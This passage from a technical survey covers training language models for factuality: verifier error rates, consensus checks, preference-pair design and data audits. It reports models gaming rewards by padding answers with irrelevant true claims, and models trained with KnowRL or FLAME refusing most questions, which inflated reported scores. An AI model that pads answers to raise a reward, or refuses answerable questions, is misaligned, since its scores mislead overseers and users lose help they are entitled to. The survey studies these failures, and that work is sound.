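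The comparison also favours EAVer because the earlier pipelines ran on GPT-4.1, while EAVer learned from Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 72.2 on FaStFact-Bench without any search. Part of EAVer's lead may therefore come from a better teacher. EAVer's lower number of searches is more clearly due to its design. When Zheng and colleagues removed the confidence rule, searches per answer on FaStFact-Bench rose from 4.1 to 7.7 and macro-F1 fell from 74.1 to 72.2.

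The preference pairs contributed little to accuracy. On the first test, Qwen2.5-7B scored 43.6 before training, 71.8 after the demonstrations and 72.3 after the pairs. The pairs did reduce false support, from 38.5 to 34.2 per cent. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model got better at rejecting unsupported claims, not just more inclined to reject. To tell which happened, one would have to compare how often it wrongly rejected supported claims before and after the pairs.

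For a developer who needs labels, the most important number is the false support rate on FaStFact-Bench. Even the best verifier in the table accepts more than a third of the claims that people found unsupported.

### Twenty claims

A verifier with a small error rate per claim is still likely to make a mistake somewhere in a long answer. Suppose it has a 5 per cent chance of mislabelling each claim, independently of the others. The chance that it labels all the claims in a 20-claim answer correctly is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36 per cent.

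If two answers make 20 claims each, and one has 19 true claims and the other 18, the better answer gets the higher score only 63 per cent of the time. The table also shows results, in per cent, for a larger gap and a higher error rate.

| True claims | Error rate per claim | Better answer scores higher | Equal scores | Worse answer scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 and 18 | 5 | 63 | 23 | 14 |
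| 19 and 18 | 15 | 54 | 17 | 29 |
| 19 and 15 | 5 | 98 | 1 | under 1 |
| 19 and 15 | 15 | 85 | 8 | 7 |

The higher rate is more realistic. On the VeriFastScore test, EAVer correctly labelled 85 per cent of the claims to which it gave high confidence, 67 per cent of those with medium confidence and 80 per cent of those with low confidence. At an error rate of 15 per cent, only 4 per cent of 20-claim answers have every claim labelled correctly. When developers turn claim scores into preferences, a one-claim difference is therefore weak ground for preferring either answer.

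In practice, a verifier's errors are not independent. Two answers to the same prompt often share claims, and if the verifier makes the same mistake about a shared claim in both, the mistake cancels out when their scores are compared. But if a source is missing, every claim that depends on it may be mislabeled, and an answer that dwells on that topic may lose several points.

### Checks without outside evidence

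Because searching is slow and expensive, some developers use the model itself to produce the labels. One method applies majority voting, which is also used for mathematics answers, to factual claims, and accepts the claims on which most samples agree. This works when the model's errors differ from sample to sample. For example, if a model hasn't learned someone's birth year, it will give a different year each time, so no year will get a majority.

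As in mathematics, the vote fails when the model is consistently wrong. Suppose a bridge opened in 1931, but a widely copied web page gives 1932. If nine of ten samples repeat 1932, the check accepts the wrong year and rejects the one correct sample. Training on these labels then makes the model more likely to answer 1932.

*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) shows that the most common answer must be right if more than $1/L$ of the samples agree on it, where $L$ is the effective number of wrong answers over which a model's errors spread. A bare majority is therefore enough when errors are spread over two wrong answers, but no level of agreement is enough when they all fall on one. In cases where the most common answer was wrong, the median $L$ was between 1.33 and 1.50 for the models tested, which corresponds to a threshold of 67 to 75 per cent. Half of these cases have an $L below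 the median and would need a higher threshold. These measurements come from tasks with computable answers, but *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) finds that samples also cluster on the wrong answer in open-domain questions.

Asking several different models is safer than asking one only if their errors differ. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) identifies this condition as decisive on reasoning tasks. It is doubtful that their errors will differ on factual claims, because models learn from many of the same web pages and can pick up the same mistakes.

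Checking claims against a model's own confidence has similar limits. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) scores fact checking on nine datasets by how well it separates true claims from false ones (the maximum is 100). A small model, Phi-4-mini, averaged 76.5 with retrieved evidence and 69.1 without. Evidence made little difference for claims about cities (95 with, 96 without) but helped a lot on PopQA, a set of questions about little-known subjects (78 with, 63 without). GPT-4.1 averaged 84.0 without any evidence, so a strong model without retrieval can check claims better than a weak model with it.

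Strong models still accept too many unsupported claims. Without search, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 42 per cent of those in FaStFact-Bench. It accepted 69 per cent on the VeriFastScore test, but some of those claims may be true, because "unsupported" there often means only that VeriScore's search found nothing.

Discarding the least confident verdicts removes only some of the errors. Liu and colleagues found that judges' stated probabilities were too high and only moderately good at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. In EAVer, verdicts were less accurate on medium-confidence claims than on low-confidence ones, even though both trigger a search. Zheng and colleagues suggest that half-familiar claims lead to vague queries, while obscure names lead to narrower queries and better evidence. For example, a search on whether Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922 returns pages that mention both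 the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922, which the verifier can easily confuse.

Labels based on agreement or confidence can still train a model to leave out claims it is uncertain about, but they cannot correct an error it repeats with confidence, because none of its own samples contradict the error.

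## Building preference pairs for factuality

A verifier labels claims one at a time, but DPO trains on a preference between two whole answers. The developer therefore needs a rule for combining dozens of claim labels into one preference. The earliest methods ranked answers by factual precision, which can reward an answer for saying very little.

### Ranking answers by precision

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) built its preference pairs without human labels. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model wrote ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people and six answers to each of 900 medical questions. GPT-3.5 split these responses into claims, and the researchers tried two ways of scoring them.

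One method scored claims with FActScore, using Wikipedia as the evidence. The other used only the model's own confidence. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, the Llama model answered it 20 times, and the claim's score was the share of samples that gave the most common answer. As described, this score does not depend on whether the claim agrees with that answer. If a biography gives 1951 as a birth year and 18 of the 20 samples say 1955, the claim still scores 0.9.

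The researchers then compared every two answers to the same prompt. They took the one with the higher average score as the chosen answer, however small the difference, and dropped ties. Ten biographies per person yield up to 45 pairs, so the 296 people yield up to 13,320.

Training a Llama 2 model on the FActScore pairs raised the number of correct claims per biography from 12.2 to 17.1 and cut the number of false ones from 5.2 to 2.0. The confidence pairs cut false claims about as much, to 2.1, but correct claims also fell, to 11.3. Because both the labels and these counts came from FActScore, the researchers had people check the biographies of a Llama 1 model. The human checks confirmed the gain, with accuracy rising from 58 to 85 per cent, but FActScore overstated accuracy both before and after training, at 67 and 92 per cent. GPT-4 also rated the trained Llama 1 model's answers as less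 conversational in 31 of 40 cases.

*FLAME* (2024) applies the same rule to a general assistant. A classifier identifies the instructions that require factual answers, and for these the answer with higher factual precision becomes the chosen one. For the rest, the pair consists of the answers that a reward model for instruction following scores highest and lowest. Before DPO, *FLAME* also fine-tunes the model on its own answers to factual instructions, because human-written answers may contain facts the model hasn't learned.

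*FLAME* reported better factuality with no loss of helpfulness. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reproduced the factuality improvement but not the helpfulness result. The retrained model's biographies scored 54.2 on FActScore, above the published 47.9, but the model won only 37.7 per cent of helpfulness comparisons with an ordinarily trained model, against a published 51.2 per cent. The replication had to use substitutes for unreleased reward models and a retired judge model, which may explain some of the difference.

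Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a different approach, which tests the model's knowledge. Llama 3 generates a question about a passage from its pretraining data and answers it several times without the passage. It then scores the answers against the passage for correctness and informativeness. If the answers are consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 generates a refusal to use as training data. In a preference pair, the refusal would be the chosen answer and one of the wrong answers would be the rejected one.

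### Short answers and padded answers

Suppose a good answer to a question needs ten facts. One sampled answer gives only three, all correct, while another gives nine correctly and gets the tenth wrong. The first has 100 per cent precision and the second has 90, so ranking by precision makes the less useful answer the chosen one.

The table compares four possible answers. $F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ is the total number of claims. $F_1@10$ combines precision and coverage, with a target of ten claims.

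| Answer | Precision (%) | $F_1@10$ (%) | $F/(T+1)$ | Needed facts given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three true claims | 100 | 46 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Nine true claims, one false | 90 | 90 | 0.82 | 9 |
| The same, plus 20 true claims on other subjects | 97 | 98 | 0.94 | 9 |

Counting supported claims corrects the preference for the three-claim answer, but all three scores based on claim counts rank the padded answer above the unpadded version.

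An answer without claims has no defined precision, so researchers must choose an arbitrary convention for handling refusals. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* includes a model that was trained with a method called FAITH and mostly gave one-word answers. On one set of long-answer prompts, the model's precision was 10 per cent counting answers without claims as zero and 78 per cent excluding them.

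Loss of detail is common but not inevitable. Training on Tian and colleagues' FActScore pairs increased the number of correct claims. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the most precise of ten sampled answers, the average number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

### Rewarding detail and relevance

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen and colleagues compared offline pairs with an online reward for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For the offline pairs, the model wrote ten answers to each of about 4,000 synthetic questions, and VeriScore was used to score their precision. For each question, they selected the two answers with the largest difference in precision, provided that it exceeded 10 percentage points and the answers' lengths differed by no more than about 10 per cent. They added the length rule because accurate answers tend to be shorter, and models trained with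 DPO had learned to write shorter answers. This left 3,700 pairs.

The online reward has three terms:

$$R(y \mid x) = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}(y \succ y_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. The second term rewards detail, with diminishing returns. The third term adds $\mu$ if a language model prefers the answer over a reference model's answer, which checks relevance and general quality. A badly formatted answer scores −1.

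The next table shows averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o judged the trained model's answer better than the original model's. All the trained models went through the same fine-tuning first.

| Training after fine-tuning | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
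| None | 55.9 | 17.5 | 51.0 |
| Offline DPO | 67.8 | 25.7 | 37.8 |
| Online: precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Online: precision and detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Online: precision and relevance ($\mu = 0.1$) | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| Online: all three ($\lambda = 0.01$, $\mu = 0.1$) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 51.8 |
| Online: all three ($\lambda = 0.1$, $\mu = 0.1$) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 45.7 |

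Training on offline pairs raised precision almost as much as the best online reward did, and matching the pairs' lengths kept the answers detailed. But GPT-4o preferred the original model's answers in most comparisons. The main online model's win rate was 16.6 points above offline DPO's. Chen and colleagues present this gap as an advantage of online training, but the relevance term in the online reward explains most of it, since removing that term lowered the win rate by 10.9 points. An offline run with pairs ranked by the full reward would have been a fairer comparison.

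Adding the detail term without the relevance term gave the highest precision and one of the lowest win rates. Chen and colleagues found that the model had filled its answers with true general statements that had little to do with the question, like the padded answer in the example.

They measured detail by the number of supported claims rather than as a fraction of a target number, because any target is partly arbitrary. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* shows that changing the set of models used to calculate the target shifted $F_1@K$ by more than 10 points for identical answers.

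The same study retrained Chen and colleagues' method, using a tenth of the training steps and updating a small adapter instead of the full model. Precision on biographies rose only from 35.8 to 36.9 per cent, and supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. The researchers don't treat this as a refutation because the training was so short. They also showed that the reward rises with the number of true but irrelevant claims, so a model could raise its reward by padding. Yet this model's biographies contained such claims no more often than those from the other methods that give long answers, so this run does not show that the reward caused padding.

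Relevance filters also make mistakes. Two people checked a sample of claims and agreed with the language model on 99 per cent of those it had kept as relevant but only 55 per cent of those it had removed. A developer who used this filter to rank answers would penalise many useful details.

### A list of what the answer should contain

A rubric states what a full answer to a particular question should cover. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each write one for every question, and a third model merged the two. Each rubric contains required and optional points. If an answer covers $r_c$ of $r_t$ required points and $o_c$ of $o_t$ optional ones, its coverage is

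$$C = \begin{cases} 0.8\, r_c/r_t & \text{if a required point is missing,} \\ 0.8 + 0.2\, o_c/o_t & \text{if all required points are present.} \end{cases}$$

(With no optional points, a complete answer scores 0.8.) The 20 irrelevant claims in the padded answer add nothing to this score.

The researchers combined coverage with a grounding term $G$, which is 1 if every factual sentence has support and 0 otherwise. They trained two models online with different combinations of the two. The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned reasoning from DeepSeek-R1's answers.

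| Reward | Fully supported answers (%) | Coverage (%) | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6 | 36.4 | 19.4 |
| $G$ | 51.2 | 16.3 | 8.6 |
| $G$ with claim count and relevance | 49.6 | 22.3 | 8.9 |
| $0.5\,G + 0.5\,C$ | 49.9 | 45.7 | 17.3 |
| $0.5\,G + 0.4\,C + 0.1$ for relevance | 38.2 | 46.1 | 17.8 |
| $C$ | 14.9 | 52.8 | 34.5 |

When grounding was the only reward, the model wrote less than half as many claims. Its answers shrank so quickly in early runs that the researchers added a penalty for very short ones. Adding the rubric almost tripled coverage and barely reduced grounding. The trade-off was larger on the second model, Qwen3-4B, where rewarding grounding alone raised the share of fully supported answers from 21 to 41 per cent, but rewarding grounding with the rubric raised it only to 26.

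This reward would be less suitable for ranking offline pairs. Because $G$ is worth 0.5 and coverage at most 0.5, a fully supported answer can never score lower than one with an unsupported sentence, however much it leaves out. If the ten facts in the example are all required points, the three-claim answer scores 0.62 and the nine-fact answer 0.36. Even "I don't know" would score 0.5 without the penalty for short answers. The problem is smaller in online training, probably because most answers have at least one unsupported sentence, so coverage decides most comparisons. For offline pairs, replacing $G$ with precision would give the three-claim answer 0.62 and the nine-fact answer 0.81.

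### When to prefer "I don't know"

A refusal is better than a wrong answer and worse than a correct one, so no fixed score for refusals suits every question. Whether a preference pair should favor the refusal depends on how likely the model is to answer correctly.

KnowRL, another method in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, gives 2 points for a correct short answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. If the model is right with probability $p$, the expected score for answering is $2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1$. This exceeds the 1 point for declining only if $p$ is more than two-thirds. If declining earned 0 points, the threshold would be one-third. The point values therefore set how confident the model should be before answering, regardless of what it knows.

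In the reproduction, models trained with KnowRL collapsed into refusing to answer when training used the published code's learning rate or skipped the initial fine-tuning stage. The published model also declined most questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Its reported score rose partly because the metric excluded refusals.

*FLAME*'s method had a milder version of this effect. It raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on the SimpleQA questions the model attempted from 18.1 to 21.5 per cent. But the model had only become more cautious. It declined 85 per cent of the questions instead of 81, and the share of all questions that it answered correctly fell from 3.4 to 3.2 per cent.

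A developer can build preference pairs according to the model's pass rate on each question. If most samples are right, the developer marks a correct answer as preferred over a refusal. If nearly all are wrong, the developer marks a refusal as preferred over a wrong answer. Without the first kind of pair, the dataset would reward refusing every question. Long answers need a finer choice than answering or refusing, because a biography can omit a doubtful birth date, or call it uncertain, and still give the rest.

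### Labels and tests from the same judge

*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) starts from an existing preference dataset in which the preferred answer was sometimes the less accurate one. GPT-4o-mini labelled each answer as factual or faulty, and the researchers swapped the two answers when the chosen one was faulty and the rejected one factual. They also had a language model rewrite correct answers to include two or three plausible errors, and used these as rejected answers.

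The final 45,000 pairs consist of 20,000 with a factual answer chosen over a faulty one, 15,000 with two factual answers and 10,000 with two faulty ones. The method, F-DPO, changes the loss for the first group:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_\theta(x,y_c) - \Delta_\theta(x,y_r) - \lambda h]\big),$$

where $h$ is 1 if only the rejected answer is faulty and 0 otherwise. With the recommended $\lambda = 100$, such a pair keeps at least half its maximum weight until the gap between the two shifts reaches 100. An ordinary pair would have almost no weight by then if $\beta$ is 0.1.

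GPT-4o-mini also scored the trained models' answers to held-out questions from the same dataset, and answers scoring below 5 out of 10 counted as hallucinations. Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate fell from 42.4 per cent to 8.4 per cent, compared with 30.2 per cent for ordinary DPO. Qwen2.5-14B's rate fell from 7.2 per cent to 0.8 per cent, while the smallest Gemma model's rose slightly, from 9.8 per cent to 11.6 per cent.

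The held-out test shows that the models learned something about GPT-4o-mini's judgements that carries over to new questions, but not whether those judgements are true. If GPT-4o-mini judges a common myth to be true, it labels the myth as factual in the training data and then gives the trained model credit for repeating it in the test. Human ratings of a sample correlated with GPT-4o-mini's at 0.8, which makes wholesale error unlikely but does not rule out mistakes shared by the training labels and the test scores.

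The labels and scores also depend on more than whether an answer is true. GPT-4o-mini has instructions to label vague or incomplete answers as faulty. In one published example, it gave a "factuality" score of 9 to an answer that refused a request to break encryption and a 1 to an answer that complied, because the second answer was unethical. Some of the measured gain in factuality may therefore come from answers that are more complete or that refuse harmful requests.

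Results on other questions are mixed. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the hallucination rate as judged by GPT-4o-mini fell slightly from 0.9 to 0.8 per cent for Qwen2.5-14B and rose from 1.7 to 3.0 per cent for Qwen3-8B. On TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test about common misconceptions, the method raised Qwen2.5-14B's score from 50.0 to 58.5 per cent, while ordinary DPO lowered it to 47.2. The TruthfulQA result is the best evidence for the method because the test is scored against a fixed answer key rather than by the judge, but it covers only one model.

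### Small differences in score

Ranking two answers by score assumes that their scores differ by more than the verifier's noise. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker et al., 2026) describes models that Thomson Reuters adapted from open Qwen models for legal, tax and journalistic research. In a research run, the model plans, searches, condenses the retrieved documents and writes a report. To build factuality pairs for the last two steps, the team paused a run just before the step and had several open-weight models write that step's output. A judge scored each text by how well the available sources supported its claims. The team used the highest-scoring text as the chosen answer and the lowest-scoring text as the rejected one, and dropped pairs whose scores differed by less than 0.10.

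In one pair, the source was an English court document about "McKenzie friends", lay people who assist someone without a lawyer. The chosen summary (0.94) said that courts may let them address the court in certain circumstances. The rejected one (0.71) said "exceptional circumstances", a condition absent from the document, and cited a case the document does not mention. Both summaries were written for the same task from the same evidence, and every model supplied both chosen and rejected texts, so the policy model could not lower the loss just by imitating one model's style.

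Most differences were smaller than in this example. Among the summarization pairs, the median difference was 0.14, so half differed by 0.10 to 0.14. Picking the extremes of several noisy scores can produce a gap of this size by chance. Suppose five models write equally accurate summaries of 20 claims each, and the judge mislabels 5 per cent of the claims independently. The highest score will exceed the lowest by about 0.11 on average. With 15 per cent mislabelled, the average gap is 0.19. Shared mistakes would narrow the gap, but a threshold of 0.10 is safe only if the judge is quite accurate. Scoring each text again before accepting a pair would remove many chance differences.

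The team doesn't report the effect of these pairs on their own. The finished large model scored 73.7 on general factuality tests, below the 76.2 of the Qwen model it was trained from. The small model improved from 58.8 to 61.1. Both models went through too many other training stages for either result to be attributed to the pairs.

The team also built pairs that need no factuality score. When a model had search tools but no evidence yet, the rejected response was an answer from memory, often with invented web addresses, and the chosen response started a search. A short program can check whether a response started a search or answered from memory. For a model with search tools, learning to search is often better than learning to say "I don't know".

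### Rejected answers that are true

Using a model's own answers as the rejected texts in preference pairs can train it against true answers. Many developers pair such an answer with a reference answer and assume that the model's answer is wrong. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) trained a Llama model on text about a collection of stories, then built pairs this way. A judge found that about two-thirds of the rejected answers were factually correct. Those answers differed from the references only in length and wording, so DPO lowered their probability because of their style.

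They fix this by reversing these pairs, so that the model's own correct answer becomes the chosen one. Each reversed pair gets a weight of $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of all pairs whose rejected answer is wrong. With 100 ordinary pairs and 200 reversed ones, the weight is one-half. The ordinary pairs then push the model towards the reference style with a total weight of 100, and the reversed pairs push it away with the same total weight. If the style difference is the same in every pair, the two effects cancel out at the start of training and leave the factual difference.

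The model answered 56.2 per cent of multiple-choice questions about the stories correctly before preference training. Ordinary DPO in its best setting reached 56.5 per cent, and removing the pairs with true rejected answers did no better. Correcting for length alone gave 57.3 per cent, and reversing the pairs gave 59.2, or 58.6 on average over three runs. The effect was larger on facts that change over time, such as who holds an office, where 85 per cent of the rejected answers were true. Ordinary DPO lowered accuracy on these facts from 88.5 to 73.8 per cent, and reversing the pairs raised it to 98.2 in a single run.

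Using only the model's own answers avoids most of this problem, because two samples from the same model differ much less in style than a sample and a reference answer. But those answers usually mix true and false claims, so ordinary DPO favours the false claims in the chosen answer and suppresses the true ones in the rejected answer. *Mask-DPO* (2025) labels each sentence as correct or incorrect, then trains only on the correct sentences in the chosen answer and the incorrect sentences in the rejected one.

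### Facts the model does not know

Training a model to state a fact it has not learned may teach it to guess. Suppose the reference answer gives 1847 as the birth year of an obscure chemist. A model that doesn't know the year can't derive it. Training may make the model memorise this date, but it also reinforces the habit of giving an exact year when asked about an obscure person, so the model will invent a year for the next chemist.

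A 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues, cited by Yamamoto and Kawahara, found that models hallucinate more when they learn new knowledge in fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues cite the same study and others to argue for training on the model's own answers instead of reference facts. This risk is also the reason for *FLAME*'s choice of fine-tuning data and for Llama 3's probing.

However, Yamamoto and Kawahara's experiment on changing facts shows that a model can learn new facts in post-training and state them accurately. Before this training, the model answered 8.6 per cent of the questions correctly. Continued pretraining on many paraphrases of each fact, along with questions and answers, raised this to 88.5 per cent, and preference pairs then raised it to 98.2. The average on six general tests fell by 1.3 points. The experiment did not measure whether the model guessed more often about subjects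 outside the training text, so it does not settle the concern. But it suggests that developers should teach new facts in a separate stage and use preference pairs for facts the model already has.

Using the model's own answers doesn't fully solve the problem. If only one in ten of its guesses is right, a pair that favours that guess rewards a lucky guess. When a claim's pass rate is that low, an admission of uncertainty is a better chosen response than the correct guess.

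### Pairs that differ mainly in truth

Matching the lengths of the two answers in a pair preserves detail, as Chen and colleagues' offline pairs show, but not relevance. Using the same prompt, evidence and set of writers for both answers, as in *Thomson*, removes many differences in style. With either method, a cautious answer can still be preferred to a fuller one. To prevent this, the two answers should also cover roughly the same rubric points, and their difference in precision should be clearly larger than the verifier's noise.

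Making one answer an edited copy of the other gives the closest control over differences unrelated to factuality. F-DPO does this by inserting invented errors, so the faulty copy can keep the length, layout and most of the wording of the original. However, the policy model may never make those errors. A developer can instead take an answer in which the model made a mistake and correct only the false claim. The corrected copy states the right fact if most of the model's samples give it, and otherwise says that the fact is uncertain, to avoid rewarding a guess. Because the two texts are nearly identical, plain DPO could make both less likely, so the loss should count only the changed words or include a term that keeps the chosen answer likely.

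Such pairs cannot teach a model to include information that it left out. That requires pairs in which both answers are equally accurate but the chosen one covers more of what the question needs. To keep the model from becoming too cautious, the developer also needs pairs in which a correct answer is preferred to a refusal, for questions the model usually gets right. If the developer labels these groups separately, they can change the proportion of one group and measure the effect on accuracy, coverage and refusals.

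## Auditing the data before training

The direct way to estimate how many labels are wrong before training is an audit, in which people judge a sample of the answers again. The Qwen team reviewed its pairs but published no error rate. An audit of a few hundred answers would have provided one.

### Drawing and judging the sample

A basic audit has five steps:

1. Divide the answers into groups (strata) by the verifier's decision, the subject and the difficulty of the question.
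2. Draw questions at random from each group and take one answer to each, because answers to the same question often share an error.
3. Have at least two people judge each answer without seeing the verifier's label. They may see the reference solution, but they must be free to call it wrong.
4. Record both verdicts before the judges discuss them, allow "cannot tell", and let a third person settle disagreements.
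5. Report the share of wrong labels in each group, with an interval.

Checking only the examples where developers expect errors finds errors efficiently, but leaves the error rate of the whole dataset unknown. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), for example, corrected a set of questions about long documents by checking those that one system answered confidently but got no marks for.

Showing judges the verifier's verdict saves time, but a judge who has seen "correct" may read less critically. The graduate students in mathematics who checked solutions to competition problems for *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) could see the preliminary verdicts.

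Suppose the judges find 10 wrong answers among 200 that the verifier accepted. The estimate $\hat p$ is 5 per cent. The Wilson interval, which works well for small rates, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the sample size and $z = 1.96$ for 95 per cent confidence. Here it runs from about 2.7 to 9.0 per cent. With 40 wrong answers among 800, it would run from 3.7 to 6.7 per cent, so four times the work roughly halves the uncertainty. Even if the judges found no errors among 200 answers, the upper limit would be 1.9 per cent.

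The developer also has to audit rejected answers to estimate the verifier's false positive and false negative rates. Suppose the verifier accepted 6,000 answers, of which 5 per cent are wrong, and rejected 4,000, of which 10 per cent are correct. It then accepted 300 of the 3,900 wrong answers, a false positive rate of 7.7 per cent, and rejected 400 of the 6,100 correct ones, a false negative rate of 6.6 per cent.

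Correcting the ten wrong labels barely improves a dataset of 100,000 answers. The developer has to find their common cause, repair or drop all the answers it affects, and audit again with a fresh sample.

### Bad groups behind a good average

The ten errors may be spread unevenly. In this example, a tenth of the accepted answers are to hard questions, and those answers contain most of the errors. Rates and intervals are percentages.

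| Group | Answers judged | Wrong | Rate | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy and medium questions | 180 | 2 | 1.1 | 0.3–4.0 |
| Hard questions | 20 | 8 | 40 | 22–61 |
| All | 200 | 10 | 5.0 | 2.7–9.0 |

The overall rate looks acceptable, but a developer who gives hard questions extra weight in training would be relying on the worst labels. Twenty answers are also too few to measure the hard group well. Judging 100 answers from each group and weighting the results by the groups' shares of the dataset works better. If the judges find 1 wrong answer in the first group and 40 in the second, the overall rate is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 40 = 4.9$ per cent. The unweighted figure, 41 of 200, would be about four times as high.

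*RREDCoT* (2026) inspected a mathematics training set compiled from other collections and found an error rate of 15 (presumably per cent). Some questions looked trivial but were labelled "Hard" and had no worked solution. Almost all of these had wrong reference answers, which may explain the label. The researchers kept only questions with a worked solution.

Grouping rejected examples by the reason for rejection can be just as useful. *LeanPRM* (2026) presents a set of proofs in ordinary language whose step labels come from the formal language Lean, without human annotation. A model judge read 100 proofs from the unfiltered pool and found an error in only 27 of the 47 labelled incorrect. To locate the source of the disagreement, the researchers then had 30 flagged steps from each of the main error classes judged blind. Some classes were failures of formalisation, such as relying on Lean's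 automation to finish a step it couldn't. Such a failure doesn't necessarily mean the written proof contains a mistake.

Checking many groups also produces false alarms. If a developer runs a separate test at the 5 per cent level on each of ten groups that have no real problem, the chance that at least one looks bad is about 40 per cent when the tests are independent. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) correct for this in *Reward Auditor*, where they test a reward model under ten kinds of disturbance, such as typing errors or changed formatting. They score each preference pair before and after the disturbance and record the drop in the probability that the model assigns to the preferred answer. They call a model unsuitable only if the drop is statistically significant and larger than a margin set in advance. Their method tests the reward model, not the labels, but a developer could use the same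 paired design to check whether reformatting answers changes a verifier's verdicts.

### How much experts miss

Experts disagree more as the material gets harder. The usual measure is kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{A - E}{1 - E},$$

where $A$ is the observed agreement and $E$ the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. In *MathDebugger* (2025), qualified annotators reached 0.87 on whether answers to simple mathematics questions were correct, but 0.76 on challenging ones.

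Five experts decided which problems to include in the wireless communication benchmark *WirelessMathBench-XL* (2025), and their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.16. They accepted 77.4 per cent of the problems. If each expert accepted about that share, two of them would agree 65 per cent of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.16 means that they actually agreed about 71 per cent of the time. These verdicts are weak evidence about any single problem. An audit with one reader per answer, such as Rao and colleagues' review of accepted solutions, cannot reveal this kind of disagreement.

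Experts can also agree and miss the same errors. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had mathematicians write and peer-review the problems in its FrontierMath benchmark. Besiroglu, Glazer and Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that second reviews of a random subsample found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The June update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 per cent of the 350, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page. The update changed or removed 38 per cent of the research-level tier and 43 per cent of the rest, so the errors were not confined to the hardest problems.

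The collection had changed since 2024, and the two reviews may have counted different things as errors. Still, much of the gap probably comes from errors the earlier reviewers missed. A confidence interval doesn't account for missed errors, because it reflects only the random variation from sampling. If reviewers notice half of the wrong answers, they will measure a true error rate of 10 per cent as about 5 per cent, however many answers they read.

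A developer can measure how many errors the reviewers miss by adding answers with known errors to the sample. If the reviewers catch 24 of 30 planted errors, they find about 80 per cent of errors, so an observed error rate of 5 per cent suggests a true rate of about 6 per cent. The planted errors should be as subtle as the real ones, which is hard to arrange.

Strong models are now useful second reviewers. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) reports on 50 theorems that researchers translated into a formal language by hand and reviewed. They then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol search for mistranslations. The models found mistakes in 11 of the 50 statements, which the researchers confirmed and fixed. In another 7 cases, the published Annals paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false.

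### Judges with search and code tools

*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) gives model judges tools for checking the two answers they compare. One tool checks facts with a method based on SAFE, and two others run code to test programs or check calculations. A model decides which tools suit the answers. After the tools run, a model reads the results and picks the better answer. If no tool seems useful, an ordinary judge decides.

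The researchers built three sets of pairs with known labels:

- Facts: GPT-4o-mini wrote two long answers to each question, and the researchers inserted errors into one of them.
- Code: 310 competition problems, each with a correct solution from the dataset and a failing one by GPT-4.
- Mathematics: the 116 GSM8K problems that GPT-4o could not solve, each with the reference solution and GPT-4o's wrong one.

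The table shows the percentage of cases in which the judges picked the correct answer. ArenaHard is a detailed prompt that asks the judge to write its own answer first.

| Pairs | Judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 63 | 81 |
| Facts | GPT-4o, ArenaHard prompt | 78 | 80 |
| Code | GPT-3.5-Turbo, simple prompt | 31 | 71 |
| Code | GPT-4o, ArenaHard prompt | 38 | 72 |

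On code, every judge without tools did worse than chance (50 per cent). The judges tended to prefer GPT-4's failing programs, possibly because the style was closer to their own. Running the code removed this preference. On facts, a better prompt achieved most of the improvement that tools did, so a developer should try improving the prompt first.

Three ordinary annotators also judged the factual pairs. They called 18 per cent of the pairs ties and agreed with the label on 77 per cent of the rest, slightly less often than the best judges did. An audit of long factual answers by people without expertise or time to look things up may therefore be less accurate than the labels it checks.

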